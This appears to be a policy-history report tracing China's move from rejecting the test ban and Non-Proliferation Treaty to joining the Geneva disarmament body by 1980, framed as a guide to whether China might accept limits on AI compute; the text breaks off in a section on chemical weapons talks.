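# China's entry into multilateral arms control, 1971–1992, and what it suggests about limits on AI compute

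## What China stood outside of in 1971

The People's Republic of China came late to arms control, the agreements by which states limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or sell. Its Communist government had ruled the mainland since 1949, but the rival government on Taiwan held the Chinese seat at the United Nations until October 1971. Beijing condemned almost every arms control agreement that the nuclear powers reached in those years. By March 1992 China sat in the standing disarmament forum in Geneva, belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency and had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Communist Party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, had once denounced as a fraud. The change came in steps, many of which required little of China at the time. This history bears on whether China might accept binding limits on AI compute, the chips and processing power that developers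 use to train and run AI systems.

### The forums and the treaties

In 1971 states debated disarmament in New York and negotiated it in Geneva.

The New York forum was the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and one vote. It passes non-binding resolutions by majority. The committee spent much of its time commenting on what others had negotiated. In a 1963 UN record, for example, delegates discuss a report from Geneva, and the Nigerian delegate welcomes the new test ban treaty, the Moscow–Washington hotline and an agreement to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space as first tentative steps towards general disarmament.

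The Geneva committee was much smaller, and the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it. It started in 1962 with 18 members and had 26 by 1971, though France had never taken its seat. It worked by consensus, so any member could formally block a proposal by objecting, but the co-chairs did much of the drafting between themselves. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the other members. The committee's present successor is the Conference on Disarmament (CD).

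The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, the government reports them to the agency, and inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material on site. Safeguards require a separate agreement, so a state can join the agency without opening its facilities to inspection.

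The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its parties into two groups. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else acquire them. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. All other parties give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their civil nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

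China had tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, early enough to join the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France in the NPT's privileged category of nuclear-weapon states. After the treaty entered into force in March 1970, a state that had not signed it could still join by depositing an instrument of accession with the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union, but it could not renegotiate the text. Beijing accused these same three governments of running a nuclear monopoly.

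### Why Beijing refused the test ban

When American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed the test ban in Moscow on 25 July 1963, China was about fifteen months from its own first test. The treaty banned open-air tests but allowed underground ones, so the three signatories could go on refining the weapons they already had. This distinction mattered a great deal to China, which would fire its first device from a tower in the open air and did not test underground until 1969.

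Beijing objected to what it saw as a nuclear monopoly. Its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of its first nuclear test, put this most plainly in a line about the nuclear powers: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." In the same statement, the government recalled having called the treaty a fraud that consolidated the position of three nuclear powers and tied the hands of everyone else. It added that the United States had conducted several dozen underground tests in the year or so since the treaty.

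Premier Zhou Enlai had gone further in September 1963, in a conversation with a Kenyan delegation that the Wilson Center has since published in translation. He listed what the treaty still allowed, including underground tests, stockpiling and American transfers of weapons data to allies, and concluded that the peace-loving countries that signed had lost the right to possess nuclear weapons. He was wrong about the text, which regulates testing and does not mention possession. His claim was closer to the truth for a country like China, which had to test before it could have a weapon it trusted and was not ready to test underground.

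Beijing also believed that the treaty was aimed at China. Peking Radio claimed that the three powers were trying "to bind China hand and foot", and the US State Department dismissed the charge as propaganda, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported that August. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, made the denial harder to believe by openly arguing against a Chinese bomb. It had promised China a sample bomb and technical data in 1957 and withdrawn the offer in 1959. Now, in a statement covered in NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, it said that China was not ready to produce nuclear arms in any quantity and that preventing their spread served the interests of all socialist countries.

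China made a counter-proposal for complete nuclear disarmament. Zhou sent it to the world's heads of government on 2 August, in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963), an official English-language weekly. All countries would renounce nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones. They would begin by closing all military bases on foreign soil, setting up four nuclear-weapon-free zones, ending exports and imports of nuclear weapons and the data for making them, and stopping all tests, including underground ones. A summit of all the world's governments would discuss the plan.

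No nuclear power was going to accept this in 1963, least of all the United States, which had by far the most foreign bases to close. But the proposal gave Beijing grounds to treat any partial measure as a trick, and it did so for years. In June 1966, according to an Associated Press story in the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*, the *People's Daily* disclosed that the American ambassador had raised a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in connection with the test ban. China had made that promise on its own in 1964 and wanted others to match it, but the newspaper called the approach a fraud. China announced that it would join neither the treaty nor any disarmament conference.

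### The attack on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1968 China had both atomic and hydrogen bombs, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons could no longer stop it from getting them, but its tone did not soften. On 13 June a *People's Daily* commentary, translated in Peking Review (1968), said Washington and Moscow were imposing the NPT on non-nuclear states "to bind them hand and foot". Peking Radio had used the same phrase about China itself five years earlier.

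Most of the argument was about asymmetry. The two superpowers could go on producing and stockpiling nuclear weapons without promising not to use them against states that had none. Those states lost the right to develop them for self-defence and accepted restrictions even on peaceful uses. The commentator quoted an old saying that magistrates may burn down houses while common people may not light lamps, and called the NPT a "thoroughly unequal treaty". Chinese readers knew the term "unequal treaty" from the agreements that foreign powers had forced on China in the nineteenth century.

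The commentator also objected, on narrower security grounds, to the "nuclear protection" that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were offering to non-nuclear states that signed. He saw this as a scheme to turn those countries into protectorates and to encircle China by extending a nuclear umbrella to India and others on its borders.

Beijing's criticism was partly fair. The asymmetry is real and written into the treaty, and India refused to sign for much the same reason. The commentary is weaker on what non-nuclear states stood to gain. A country that gives up the bomb has some assurance that its neighbours have done the same, which may be worth more to it than an option it never meant to use. Beijing showed no interest in this benefit in 1968.

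### Who may hold the bomb, and who is to blame for its spread

Both refusals reflected a view of proliferation that differed from Washington's and, by 1963, Moscow's. Zhou had remarked in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. In August 1963 the government offered a more selective version: "Whether or not nuclear weapons help peace depends on who possesses them." It argued that they endangered peace in imperialist hands but protected it in socialist hands, and that the more socialist countries had them the better, so long as the imperialists refused a complete ban. The CIA's *Daily Report Supplement World Reaction Series* had already noted that on 28 July the Chinese news agency was presenting the test ban as a device to keep the bomb from socialist countries that lacked it.

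This seems to conflict with the counter-proposal of 31 July, which would have banned all trade in nuclear weapons and the data for making them. The trade ban was probably part of a package that ended with nobody having the bomb, and without that package Beijing saw no reason to keep the weapon from its friends.

After its own nuclear test, China did see a reason to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1965 Chen Yi, the foreign minister, declared that China would help others with the peaceful use of atomic energy but that it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". China reportedly turned down a request for weapons help from President Nasser of Egypt in the late 1960s and another from Libya in 1970. By 1971 Zhou Enlai was also telling foreign visitors that he worried about a nuclear-armed Japan. A country with its own bomb has less to gain from other countries getting one,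 and Chinese leaders seem to have recognized this well before they changed their public language. But this restraint was only a policy, and China could have dropped it at any time without breaking an agreement.

Beijing held to its account of why nuclear weapons spread. Diplomats distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of the weapons to more states, from vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. The NPT deals mainly with the horizontal kind. Chinese officials maintained that vertical proliferation causes horizontal proliferation because the superpowers' arsenals frighten other states into building their own. They argued that controls on the spread would therefore fail until those arsenals shrank. As late as 1985, Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, called it one-sided to address only horizontal proliferation.

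China's own history supports the claim that the superpowers caused proliferation. By one historian's count, the United States threatened China with nuclear weapons seven times in the 1950s, and Mao Zedong began the bomb programme in the middle of that decade. The claim is weaker as a general rule. Zhou's worry about Japan did not depend on the superpowers building more warheads, and India's interest in a bomb was in good part a response to China's. The theory was also convenient for China, because it implied that the superpowers had to act first and that China had no obligations until they did.

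### Four questions for every later step

Joining an institution can mean anything from attending its meetings to opening factories to its inspectors, so it helps to ask the same questions about each step China took after 1971. Did it limit China's own weapons or its freedom to test them? Did it open Chinese facilities to inspection, and if so, who chose the facilities? Did it limit what China could export? How easily could China withdraw?

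In this report, a step is low-commitment if it limits none of China's own weapons, opens no facility that China has not chosen to open, and requires China to give up few or no exports. The definition does not include ease of withdrawal, though that affects how far a promise can be relied on. The export condition depends on what China is selling at the time, so the same clause may block almost no exports in one decade and many in the next.

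The table applies the questions to what was on offer in 1971.

| | Limits China's own weapons? | Opens Chinese facilities? | Limits Chinese exports? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | No | No | No | Nothing to leave; China can vote no or stay away |
| Geneva committee | No | No | No | An empty chair, as with France |
| IAEA membership | No | Only under a separate agreement | No | Written notice |
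| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes, it ends open-air tests | No | No | Three months' notice |
| NPT, as a nuclear-weapon state | No, only a duty to negotiate | No | Yes: no weapons to anyone, and nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards | Three months' notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council |

Of the treaties China had not signed, only the test ban would have hurt it. All but one of China's nuclear tests by the end of 1971 had been in the atmosphere, so signing would have meant stopping them or quickly moving the programme underground.

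The NPT is the surprising row. It would not have limited China's arsenal or required inspections there, and in 1971 China had hardly any nuclear exports to lose. Joining was a low-commitment step by the definition above, yet China refused for another two decades. The treaty's legal terms cannot explain this refusal. Joining would have meant endorsing a division of the world that Beijing had spent years calling illegitimate, and doing so alongside the Soviet Union, with which it had fought on the border in 1969. The four questions do not measure this kind of drawback, which was probably the largest China faced in 1971.

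## The UN seat and the refusal to negotiate, 1971–1977

Taking the Chinese seat at the United Nations had none of the drawbacks that kept Beijing out of the NPT. China did not have to sign an arms control treaty or endorse a division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and it entered on terms it had set itself.

### What came with the seat

On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognised Beijing's representatives as the only lawful representatives of China and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, who led the government on Taiwan. The United States wanted Taiwan to keep a place in the Assembly and backed a draft requiring a two-thirds majority for any proposal to remove it. Just before the vote on Resolution 2758, the Assembly rejected that draft by 59 votes to 55, according to the United Nations' *Political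 and security questions*, a chapter of its yearbook for 1971. An American motion to vote separately on the expulsion clause then failed by 61 to 51. The 76 votes for the resolution were slightly more than two thirds of the 111 cast for or against, though some delegations may have joined the majority only once they could see which side would win.

Another American draft resolution would have given Beijing the permanent seat on the Security Council but left Taiwan in the General Assembly. The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered in August 1971 that it would have nothing to do with the United Nations on those terms. Two months later Beijing got China's seat in both bodies, and Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that holding out had worked.

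The seat gave Beijing a veto in the Security Council, where its delegates first appeared on 23 November, and a vote in the Assembly and its First Committee. It also led other international bodies to accept Beijing, though none could make it take part. UNESCO recognised Beijing within four days and the International Labour Organisation within about three weeks. The Food and Agriculture Organization, which Taiwan had left in 1951, offered to let Beijing take up China's place whenever it wished. The IAEA's board followed in December, more than a decade before China joined the agency.

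China also inherited no arms control treaties. Taiwan had ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the NPT in China's name. In September 1972 the Chinese foreign minister notified the UN Secretary-General that everything Taiwan had signed for China since October 1949 was void, and that his government would study the treaties before deciding whether to join them.

### The Soviet proposal for a world disarmament conference

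The Chinese delegation's first test was a request the Soviet Union had made to the Assembly before the delegation arrived. Moscow wanted the Assembly to call a world disarmament conference open to every state, including those outside the United Nations. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *World disarmament conference* (1984), the non-aligned states had raised the idea at their first summit in 1961, and the Assembly had endorsed it in 1965. Moscow had separately suggested a meeting of the five nuclear powers, which Beijing had turned down in July.

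The conference looked harder to refuse, because in 1963 China had itself proposed a summit of all the world's governments to discuss banning nuclear weapons. Qiao Guanhua (Chiao Kuan-hua in UN documents of the time), the vice foreign minister who led the delegation, gave his first speech on 15 November, a general statement of policy that repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Three days later China carried out another nuclear test, and the announcement in Peking Review (1971) repeated the promise. Qiao addressed the Soviet proposal on 24 November, in a speech printed in full in the record of the UN General Assembly's *1995th Plenary Meeting* (1971).

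He began by disputing that everyone should disarm. He argued that many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America were facing aggression and needed stronger defences. He named Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, the Palestinians, and the movements fighting colonial rule in southern Africa. He said that asking the same of aggressors and victims could only help the aggressors. In his view, the danger of war came from the two superpowers, which had well over a million troops and thousands of bases abroad, so they should act first.

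China still wanted a world conference, he went on, but one with a clear aim. It should discuss the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, starting with an agreement by all nuclear states never to use them. Before that, the United States and the Soviet Union should do two things:

- promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them at all against non-nuclear states or nuclear-weapon-free zones;
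- dismantle all their nuclear bases in other countries and bring home the nuclear weapons and forces stationed there.

China already met both conditions, since it had promised not to use nuclear weapons first and had none abroad. The United States could not accept them, because it kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Western Europe and relied on the threat of using them first to deter a Soviet conventional attack. Qiao said the promise should be easy for anyone who truly wanted to avoid nuclear war. But inspectors cannot verify such a promise, and when the Soviet Union made one in 1982, NATO governments put little trust in it.

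Qiao was more flexible on procedure. China still preferred a meeting of heads of government, as it had in 1963, but would listen to other ideas, and it did not mind whether the conference met inside or outside the United Nations. He was firm that all countries, large or small, should have an equal say. China would never join disarmament talks among the nuclear powers behind the backs of other countries, and would "never join the so-called club of nuclear Powers". He said the conference proposed by the Soviet Union had no fixed aim and would become "a permanent club for endless discussions", and he asked the Assembly not to vote on the proposal that session.

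Jacob Malik, his Soviet counterpart, replied, and the two clashed twice in three days. The N.Z. Press Association's *New cold war in U.N* reported that diplomats thought the quarrel had brought a new cold war to the Assembly. It added that the United States also opposed the Soviet proposal for the time being. Washington doubted that so large a meeting could negotiate anything, whereas Beijing complained that the Soviet Union had not committed to anything beforehand. Shelving the proposal was the best result available to both, and they largely got it. The Assembly put off the Soviet draft and settled in December for a resolution saying that states should give the idea careful consideration.

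### An empty seat on the preparatory committee

The Assembly discussed the conference again in 1972. That November, Qiao accused the superpowers of collaborating to dominate the world and challenged Moscow to prove it wanted a permanent ban on using nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Delegate from the People's Republic of China Alleges Soviet-United States "Collaboration"*, 1972). At the same session, the Assembly set up a Special Committee on the conference, and the Assembly's president held four seats open for nuclear powers that had not agreed to serve.

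By October 1973 the committee had held only eight meetings, all unofficial. China, the United States, Britain and France had left their seats empty, so the Soviet Union was the only nuclear power attending. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1938th Meeting* (1973), the Hungarian delegate opposed suggestions to give the four seats to other countries or to restrict the committee to non-nuclear states, which would have removed the Soviet Union too.

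In December the Assembly chose a version of the second option. It created a new Ad Hoc Committee of 40 non-nuclear states and invited the nuclear powers to co-operate with it or just "maintain contact". Those that attended would have the same rights as members. Britain and France now joined the Soviet Union in attending, while China and the United States dealt with the committee only through its Iranian chairman, Fereydoun Hoveyda.

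The committee had to report by consensus, so it mostly set the governments' positions side by side. China's conditions, as it recorded them, had grown since Qiao's speech in 1971. In that speech, he had asked the superpowers to withdraw nuclear forces and close nuclear bases before a conference met. He had called a withdrawal of all their troops a just demand, but had not made it a condition. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on the World Disarmament Conference* (1974), China now required the nuclear powers to bring home all their armed forces and dismantle every foreign base, nuclear or not. This would have taken American troops out of Japan and South Korea. It would also have removed the Soviet divisions in Mongolia, on China's northern border, which a purely nuclear withdrawal might have left in place.

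China widened its terms while the project was stalling, so they look more like a statement of what it wanted from the superpowers in general than an attempt to make the conference happen. The conference never met, though the UN disarmament yearbook still had a chapter on it in 1984.

### Not participating in the vote

In these years China often declined to take part in votes on UN resolutions it disliked. Its delegates sat in the room and announced that they were not participating, which kept China out of the tally. A no vote or an abstention would have been recorded.

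Not participating in a General Assembly vote has the same legal effect as abstaining, since the Assembly counts only yes and no votes when calculating majorities. Politically, though, a state that abstains accepts that the question is a proper one and declines to choose. By not participating, China could suggest that the exercise was illegitimate, or that it had no part in it, without opposing the countries that supported it.

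The practice mattered more in the Security Council, where a Chinese no vote was a veto. In October 1973, after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Council set up a peacekeeping force by 14 votes to none, with China not participating. Beijing opposed UN peacekeeping on principle, but Egypt wanted the force and China valued Egypt's friendship. Staying out of the vote allowed China to avoid endorsing the force without blocking it.

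It is hard to count how often China did this on disarmament, because the UN's roll-call lists do not distinguish a delegation that was present but took no part in a vote from one that was out of the room. Only what delegates said at the meeting shows the difference. In December 1971, within weeks of China's arrival, the Assembly commended the new convention banning biological weapons by 110 votes to none, with only France abstaining. China appears to have been present without taking part.

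China was willing to vote against measures that might affect its own forces. It opposed resolutions calling for an end to nuclear tests, usually with Albania, then its closest ally in Europe. It also voted against a 1973 Soviet proposal that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and spend the savings on aid to developing countries. Opposing the aid was awkward for a government that claimed to speak for those countries, but the proposal would have required China to cut its own military budget, which it did not even publish at the time.

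These cases suggest that China tended to oppose proposals that affected its weapons, and to sit out votes on popular proposals that it disliked but that imposed no obligations on it. This rough pattern is based on a handful of votes, and a full count might well complicate it.

### The chair China did not have in Geneva

China took no part in the Geneva disarmament committee either. Unlike France, which left its seat empty, China had no seat, because Taiwan had never been a member. Beijing would have needed an invitation, which in practice required the agreement of the American and Soviet co-chairs.

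China showed little sign of wanting one. GAO's *United Nations Special Session on Disarmament*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's auditors, listed France and China as countries that had not actively participated in recent disarmament work. The UN General Assembly's First Committee was then the only regular disarmament forum that included all five nuclear powers.

Beijing's reasons for staying out of the Geneva disarmament committee must mostly be inferred, but the most likely one is that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it. Qiao had insisted that a handful of countries should not settle disarmament on behalf of the rest, and sitting under those co-chairs would have undercut his complaint. The UN abolished the co-chairmanship when it reformed the committee in 1978, and China later took a seat. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Mao had died in 1976 and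 much else in Chinese policy was changing too.

The technical work in Geneva may also have put Beijing off. In the First Committee, a delegate could take part just by making speeches and voting or declining to vote. The Geneva members were spending much of their time on a ban on chemical weapons. By 1973 they had a draft treaty from the socialist countries and working papers from the non-aligned members and Japan, and were arguing over which weapons to cover and how to check compliance. To contribute, China would have needed specialists and detailed instructions for its delegates. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and state, had badly disrupted its universities and foreign ministry.

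### The exception: the Latin American protocol

China did join one nuclear agreement in these years, a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Latin American countries opened the treaty for signature in 1967 to make their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its parties agree not to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons and not to let anyone else station them on their territory. China signed Additional Protocol II, which is for the nuclear powers, in August 1973 and deposited its ratification in June 1974, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008). The list has no other entry dated between 1971 and 1977.

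A nuclear power that joins the protocol must respect the region's nuclear-free status and must not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties. It must also not help anyone break the treaty in the region, which rules out supplying nuclear weapons to a member or stationing them on its soil.

In November 1972 China announced that it would not use nuclear weapons against the Latin American zone or send them there, but it did not sign the protocol. Mexico, which had led the negotiation of the treaty, kept pressing for a signature, and the Assembly also urged the nuclear powers to join. China agreed to sign when the Mexican president visited Beijing in April 1973. On signing, it declared that its position on disarmament had not changed and that it still opposed the NPT and the test ban.

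Applied to the protocol, the four questions give these answers:

- **China's own weapons.** The protocol set no limit on how many China could build or on testing at home. It did restrict where China could place or use them, but China had already promised never to use them against non-nuclear states, and in 1973 none of its missiles could reach Latin America.
- **Inspection.** It opened no Chinese facility. The treaty's inspections apply to the Latin American members.
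- **Exports.** It barred China from supplying nuclear weapons to the region, which China had no plans to do, and left peaceful nuclear trade alone.
- **Way out.** China could withdraw on three months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were at stake.

This step committed China to little. But until then China had made its promises about using nuclear weapons by declaration, and could have revised them the same way. The protocol made one of those promises a treaty obligation to particular countries.

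The protocol suited Beijing very well diplomatically. China had opened relations with several Latin American governments since 1971, including those of Mexico, Argentina and Peru, and it wanted to be seen as a friend of the developing world. The protocol also embarrassed Moscow. Britain and the United States had already ratified it, and France did so in March 1974. When China followed in June, the Soviet Union was the only nuclear power that had not joined, and it did not sign until 1978. Beijing had been accused for years of being the obstacle to disarmament, and it could now make the same accusation against Moscow.

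The Latin American treaty has the same asymmetry that China had denounced in the NPT in 1968, and it also requires its members to accept IAEA safeguards. China agreed to respect this arrangement while refusing to join the NPT and staying out of the IAEA, so its objection to the NPT cannot have been to inequality alone. It probably mattered that non-nuclear states had written the Latin American treaty for their own region, and that its protocol contained a promise not to use nuclear weapons against them. The *People's Daily* had attacked the NPT for lacking that promise.

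### Obstruction or apprenticeship

One could see China's conduct in these years as obstruction. It set conditions for the disarmament conference that the superpowers were bound to reject, asked the General Assembly not to vote, stayed off the preparatory committee and then widened its conditions. Its calls for complete disarmament committed it to nothing in the meantime, and it continued its nuclear tests.

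But the United States also opposed the conference and kept the same distance from the 1974 committee, while Britain and France stayed away until that year. China also made little use of the veto, its strongest means of obstruction. *China in the United Nations*, a November 1971 editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, quoted *The Economist*'s prediction that Qiao would open by denouncing great-power privilege and then openly use it, perhaps within weeks. Qiao did denounce it, as predicted, but China cast only two public vetoes in the period, both in 1972 and neither about disarmament. A government intent on obstruction would probably have used the veto more and sat out fewer votes.

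A kinder interpretation is that China was a newcomer learning the procedures. Its diplomats had been shut out of the United Nations for 22 years, and they now had to respond to dozens of resolutions on subjects they had never had to vote on. Not participating helped them avoid offending friends by mistake. The Latin American protocol could then have been a first exercise, on a subject where a mistake would do little harm.

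Inexperience explains China's caution better than its refusals. Qiao could already use Assembly procedure to his advantage. Nine days after his first speech there, he kept a rival's draft from coming to a vote. A delegation that wanted to learn how states negotiate arms control would also have shown more interest in the Geneva talks. And if China had been learning, it should have become more willing to negotiate over time. Instead, it joined no further arms control agreement between June 1974 and the end of 1977, and its terms for the world conference were stricter in 1974 than in 1971.

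Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains more than either account. China resisted the conference and voted against the budget cuts, both of which the Soviet Union had proposed, and it signed the protocol, which the Soviet Union had not signed. Rivalry does not explain everything, since China also voted against resolutions on nuclear testing that had many other sponsors, and the simpler motive for those votes was that China was still testing.

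Beijing justified its refusal to negotiate mainly by two principles: that every state should have an equal say, and that the superpowers bore a special responsibility. It kept both long after its conduct had changed, and they did not prevent it from joining the NPT in 1992. Three years later, in a white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office (1995) still maintained that every nation had the right to take part in disarmament decisions on an equal basis and that the states with the largest arsenals bore a special responsibility.

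## Joining the Geneva disarmament body, 1978–1989

In 1978 the United Nations reorganized the Geneva disarmament committee and gave its members, at least formally, the equal say that China had been demanding. China stayed out for the new body's first year, then took its seat in February 1980.

### The end of the co-chairmanship

The General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament from 23 May to 1 July 1978. The non-aligned countries had pressed for it because the world disarmament conference was making no progress and the American and Soviet co-chairs still ran the Geneva committee. France was still boycotting that committee and wanted it replaced.

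China took part. On 8 June it submitted changes to the draft declaration, which the United Nations printed in *Amendments to section II (Declaration) of the draft Final Document* (1978). In its proposed opening, China accused the superpowers, as it had before, of "energetically expanding their arms" and stepping up their aggression. The Assembly chose instead to warn about human self-extinction without blaming any country. But it also declared in the Final Document, which it approved by consensus, that the nuclear powers with the largest arsenals bear a special responsibility for nuclear disarmament. China had argued this since 1971, and the United States and the Soviet Union had now accepted it in writing.

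The Assembly also replaced the Geneva committee with a new Committee on Disarmament. The chair, which the United States and the Soviet Union had shared, now rotated monthly among the members in alphabetical order. Membership rose from 31 to 40, with a place for each of the five nuclear powers. The members set their own rules and agenda, taking account of the Assembly's recommendations. In 1984 the committee became the Conference on Disarmament (CD), with the same powers.

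China would no longer have to sit under American and Soviet chairmen, but the two governments still tried to settle some matters between themselves. In early 1980 they were negotiating a test ban privately with Britain and holding separate talks with each other on chemical weapons.

The new committee first met in January 1979. France attended from the start, but China waited until 10 December to notify the UN Secretary-General that it would attend from February 1980. The reason for the delay is unclear. China had opened diplomatic relations with the United States and fought a border war with Vietnam in 1979, so its diplomats were busy with other matters. The members spent much of the 1979 session writing rules of procedure, so China, which had insisted on an equal say, arrived after the others had settled how the body would work. China does not seem to have minded, probably because the rules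 required consensus.

### Zhang Wenjin's opening speech

The United Nations' *Final Record of the Fifty-Third Meeting* (1980) lists fifteen Chinese delegates at the 5 February meeting, compared with nine from the Soviet Union and five from the United States. Zhang Wenjin, a vice foreign minister, led the Chinese delegation. He called the larger membership and the new system of chairmanship "a significant step towards democratization" and gave no other reason for China's decision to join.

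He then attacked the Soviet Union, which he did not name but everyone recognised. He said that it produced a new disarmament proposal every year while building weapons faster than ever, and that it had now sent its army into Afghanistan. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, interrupted twice to ask the chairman to keep Zhang to the subject. The chairman, Donald McPhail of Canada, let Zhang continue, citing rule 30, which allows any member to raise whatever it considers relevant to the committee's work. The invasion cannot explain China's decision to join, because China had announced that it was coming about two weeks before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December.

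The second half of the speech contained more that was new. Zhang conceded that general and complete disarmament was "very difficult or even impossible" under present conditions, and said states should agree on partial measures in the meantime. Beijing had long dismissed such measures as tricks, but Zhang now named several he thought worth pursuing, including bans on particular types of weapon, nuclear-weapon-free zones, guarantees for non-nuclear states, and the withdrawal of troops and bases from foreign soil.

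Zhang was much less enthusiastic about measures that would have affected China's nuclear forces. He argued that a halt to production would let the leading states keep their lead and go on threatening the rest, and that an end to testing would not by itself shrink anyone's arsenal. He also thought it unfair to ask non-nuclear states to renounce the bomb while the superpowers kept building, though he added that China did not encourage its spread. He believed that the states with the largest arsenals should cut first, and that the other nuclear powers should join in only once the gap was as small as possible. Other countries would have had to carry out most of the partial measures Zhang liked, with chemical weapons the main exception.

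China follows Canada in the alphabet, so its delegation held the chair in only its second month on the committee, when the committee set up four working groups, including one on chemical weapons. Ambassador Yu Peiwen presided, and *Statement made by the Chairman of the Committee on Disarmament* (Yu, 1980) is his address to the members on 27 March. At the end of the session, he put his government's views on record in *Statement by Ambassador Yu Peiwen of the People's Republic of China* (Yu, 1980), a three-page text of 7 August that became official document CD/136.

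### Why a seat cost little

At the start of each year, the committee's chairman drafted an agenda with the secretary's help, and every member had to accept it. In 1980 the chairman worked from ten broad areas that the members had agreed on the year before. Members could speak on a wide range of subjects in the full meeting, as Issraelyan discovered, but detailed work required a working group with a mandate, a sentence or two that defined its task. Members fought over mandates more than over almost anything else. The wording determined whether a group could negotiate a treaty or only examine issues, which it could do indefinitely without producing one.

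Any member could object to the agenda, the mandate, the group's report or a finished treaty text. If no member objected, the text went to the General Assembly, which could recommend it to governments. The treaty then bound only the governments that chose to join. China therefore had several chances to stop a treaty it disliked, and could still refuse to sign one that went through.

A state's right to refuse a treaty matters because other states can bypass its objection in Geneva. In 1996 India blocked the test ban treaty there, but Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it over India's protest. India never signed the treaty, so it has no obligations under it.

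The consensus rule also allows one member to hold up everyone else. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis, 2004), a study of Chinese nuclear policy, describes how China did so from 1999. China would not agree to talks on ending the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons unless the CD also negotiated on weapons in space. The United States opposed negotiating on space weapons, and the CD went years without a programme of work. In 2025, the CD's five subsidiary bodies held professional discussions but could not agree on substantive reports, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025).

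Membership required time and expertise. According to the United Nations record for 1980, the body met from 5 February to 29 April and from 12 June to 9 August, about twenty weeks in all. China needed people who could follow arguments about chemistry and seismology for that long, and it built up a disarmament staff over the decade.

The consensus rule also made objections more visible than they were in New York, where China could sit out a vote. In Geneva, a decision passed unless a member objected, and a member that objected had to explain itself to the other 39. A delegation that wanted neither to support nor to block a working group could let the others set it up and then stay out of it.

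### The nuclear test ban

In April 1982 the committee created a working group on a nuclear test ban, with a mandate limited to verification and compliance. China and France, which were both still testing, declined to take part but did not use their right to block the group.

China missed little by staying out of the group on nuclear testing. The group could not negotiate a treaty, and after 1983 the members failed to agree on a new mandate, so no such group met again until 1990.

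China changed its position during this gap. Lewis found in the CD's records that on 19 February 1985 Ambassador Qian Jiadong said China was willing to "reconsider" its position if the CD set up a committee on a test ban. On 13 February 1986, he said China would take part in such a committee. The following month, China also pledged to carry out no more atmospheric tests.

Lewis connects the change with the state of the weapons programme. After a test in December 1984, China did not test again for thirty months. It had apparently met its deployment goals for its first generation of nuclear missiles, and from July 1985 the Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on testing. Two senior Chinese weapons scientists, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, began to worry that the United States would agree to a ban. They reasoned that the Americans were learning less from each new test and could stop whenever politics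 required it. China could not yet stop, because it had tested the principles of a smaller warhead but had not turned them into a weapon. A report dated 2 April 1986 asked the party's Central Committee to speed up testing so that China could finish the smaller warhead before a ban, and the committee approved it.

So Chinese diplomats were offering to discuss a test ban while Chinese scientists were asking for more tests. These positions were consistent, because a government that expects a ban has reason to want to help write it and to finish its warhead before the ban takes effect. Lewis treats the scientists' report as a sign that China was preparing for a ban much earlier than its later bargaining suggested, which seems right.

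Qian's two statements are weaker evidence. There was no committee for China to join, and the Reagan administration opposed negotiating a ban, so he could be fairly sure that nobody would take up the offer soon. The first statement came three weeks before Mikhail Gorbachev took power and five months before the Soviet moratorium, so China was not simply responding to Moscow. The real commitment came in the 1990s, when, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, China attended important talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty from beginning to end for the first time.

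### Chemical weapons

The committee was drafting a chemical weapons treaty, and China joined in. Lewis calls this the Chinese delegation's first full participation in an arms control negotiation, and thinks the expertise it gained helped it in the test ban talks.

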